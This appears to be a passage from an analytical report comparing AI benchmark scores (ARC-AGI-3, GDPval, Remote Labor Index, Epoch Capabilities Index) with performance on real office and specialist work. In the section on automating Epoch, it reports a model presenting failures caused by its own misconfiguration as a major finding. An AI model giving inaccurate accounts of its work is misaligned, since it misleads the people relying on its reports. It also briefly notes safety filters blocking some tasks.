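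GPT-5.2 scores much higher on tasks with clear instructions. Like the Remote Labor Index, OpenAI's GDPval measures how often AI does at least as well as a professional. Towards AI's *TAI #183* reports that GPT-5.2 did so in 70.9% of GDPval comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, it did so on 2.5% of projects. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* notes that the strong GDPval results are for well-defined tasks from 44 occupations. The two tests also cover different kinds of work, so clearer instructions may explain only part of the gap.

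Even the freelance projects are simpler than most jobs. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on both tests to go along with real usefulness. But they describe the tasks as relatively self-contained, so a high score wouldn't mean AI could do a whole job.

### Astra and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Neither test has a result for GPT-6 Astra, the model that led ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026. The Remote Labor Index results predate it, and EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI didn't report a GDPval score. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, allows a broader comparison.

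The index uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which applies the S-shaped formula from item response theory (see the section on simulated laboratories) to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Fitting the formula to all the known scores gives estimates of each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. Models don't all have to take the same tests, because the method accounts for each benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between index scores are meaningful.

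Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an overall index score of 166 for Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index. On the software engineering version, Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167.

Three points is a small difference. The best overall score has been rising by 14 points a year, so it gains three points in about two and a half months. The difference is also close to the margin of error. The 90% confidence intervals for leading models extend about three points either way, which implies a standard error of about 1.8 points for each model and 2.6 for the difference between two. If the software scores are equally precise and their errors are independent, there is about a one-in-eight chance that Astra was really the better of the two. The software scores are probably less precise,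 because they are based on fewer benchmarks.

Other evidence on software is mixed. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested models on private company code, using only ten tasks. It also ranked Fable 5.1 first, with 38.8%, and Astra second. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls Astra state-of-the-art in software engineering. Fable 5.1 was probably slightly better, but the ranking depends on the choice of tests.

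Astra's gain over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was much larger on ARC-AGI-3 than in office work. In the standard harness, the ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, while the overall index rose only from 162 to 166. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the score on a test of business workflows rose from 60% to 69%. On a test of long office assignments, Astra was about 90 Elo points ahead of Sol, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 63% of direct comparisons, although Sol's work was better presented.

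### Trying to automate a research office

In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI tried to get AI models to do his job, and they failed all of his tasks. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, 2026) argues that building ever more complex benchmarks is the wrong way to anticipate automation.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) extended this trial to five kinds of work that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. They judged the results by the standards they apply to employees. Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for first, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. The work on every task would still have needed revision, since a single serious fault can make it unusable.

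Astra made one such mistake when it ran a small experiment on other models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then it reported these failures as a major finding about the models' abilities. An agent with a wrong theory in an ARC-AGI-3 game would eventually stop making progress, but Astra could finish its report without correcting the mistake.

The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. They were also weak at picking up patterns from examples, which is surprising because language puzzles test this skill. Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphics and asked for a new one in the same style. It produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a clean and simple one. Unlike a puzzle's examples, which lead to one right answer, examples of a house style leave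 many choices open, and the designer has to judge what readers will understand.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the capabilities index. GPT-6.2 Astra had also scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3. These results somewhat understate progress, because Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the October trial after Fable 5.1 learned to do it acceptably most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that task.

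### Do the ARC tests anticipate useful advances?

ARC Prize claims that its earlier tests predicted major breakthroughs, "from reasoning models to coding agents". R&D World reports that the organisation also called Astra's result a step-function change in what leading models can do. ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. Success on the games could plausibly matter elsewhere, because an agent that could do the same with a company's accounts or a faulty machine would be very useful.

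The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that success on benchmarks doesn't show that a system will be robust in open-ended situations, but Astra impressed him. In the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, a user named gleem quotes Marcus as writing that reports suggest "a genuine advance" and that he finds Astra's use of symbolic models vindicating after campaigning for them for nearly a decade. The user adds that Marcus needs to see more.

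A November test of specialist work supports Marcus's objection. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, gave models 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and materials science. Three of the models also have scores on both ARC tests:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, best harness | GDPx |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 100% | 19.3% |
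| Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.1% | 10.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.7% | 16.4% |

All three models have nearly mastered the ARC tests but fail most of the specialist tasks. Carbon is slightly ahead of Fable 5.2 on both ARC tests, but its GDPx score is only two-thirds of Fable 5.2's. The real gap may be larger, because safety filters stopped Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra from attempting some tasks.

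ARC Prize's claim holds up better as a description of progress from one generation of models to the next. Scores on its tests, on the capabilities index and on freelance work have all risen quickly. But a prediction would have to specify which kinds of work models will master and when, and ARC Prize's launch announcement does not.

### What differs besides puzzle skill

A general index already ranks models well on paid work. Seven models have scores on both the Epoch Capabilities Index and the Remote Labor Index:

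| Model | Capabilities index | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 1.3% |
| Grok 4 | 146.9 | 2.1% |

The rank correlation is 0.93. Both reversals in rank are small. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 differ by five projects out of 240, and Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 differ by two. If puzzle scores ranked these models equally well, that wouldn't show that puzzle skill was the reason.

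Fable 5 probably reasons better than Grok 4, but it is also newer and had a stronger harness. It may be better at reading images and operating software too. It had a budget of $150 per project instead of the default $50 because it costs more to run.

Evidence from how people use models at work is also hard to interpret, because people choose the model they expect to do best at a task, correct its mistakes and may stop giving it work it does badly. A company might report that a model with a high puzzle score saves its staff many hours, but the saving could come from the staff's skill at choosing which tasks to give it and checking its work.

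An experiment could avoid most of these problems by training one of two otherwise identical models on puzzles and then testing both on paid work. In the Seed1.5-Thinking experiment in the previous section, extra puzzles raised exam scores by at most 1.9 points. The Remote Labor Index is probably too small to detect an effect of that size. With 240 projects and an automation rate near 16%, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 3.3 points if their results are independent. Comparing the models project by project would reduce that error, but detecting the effect reliably would probably still require many more projects.
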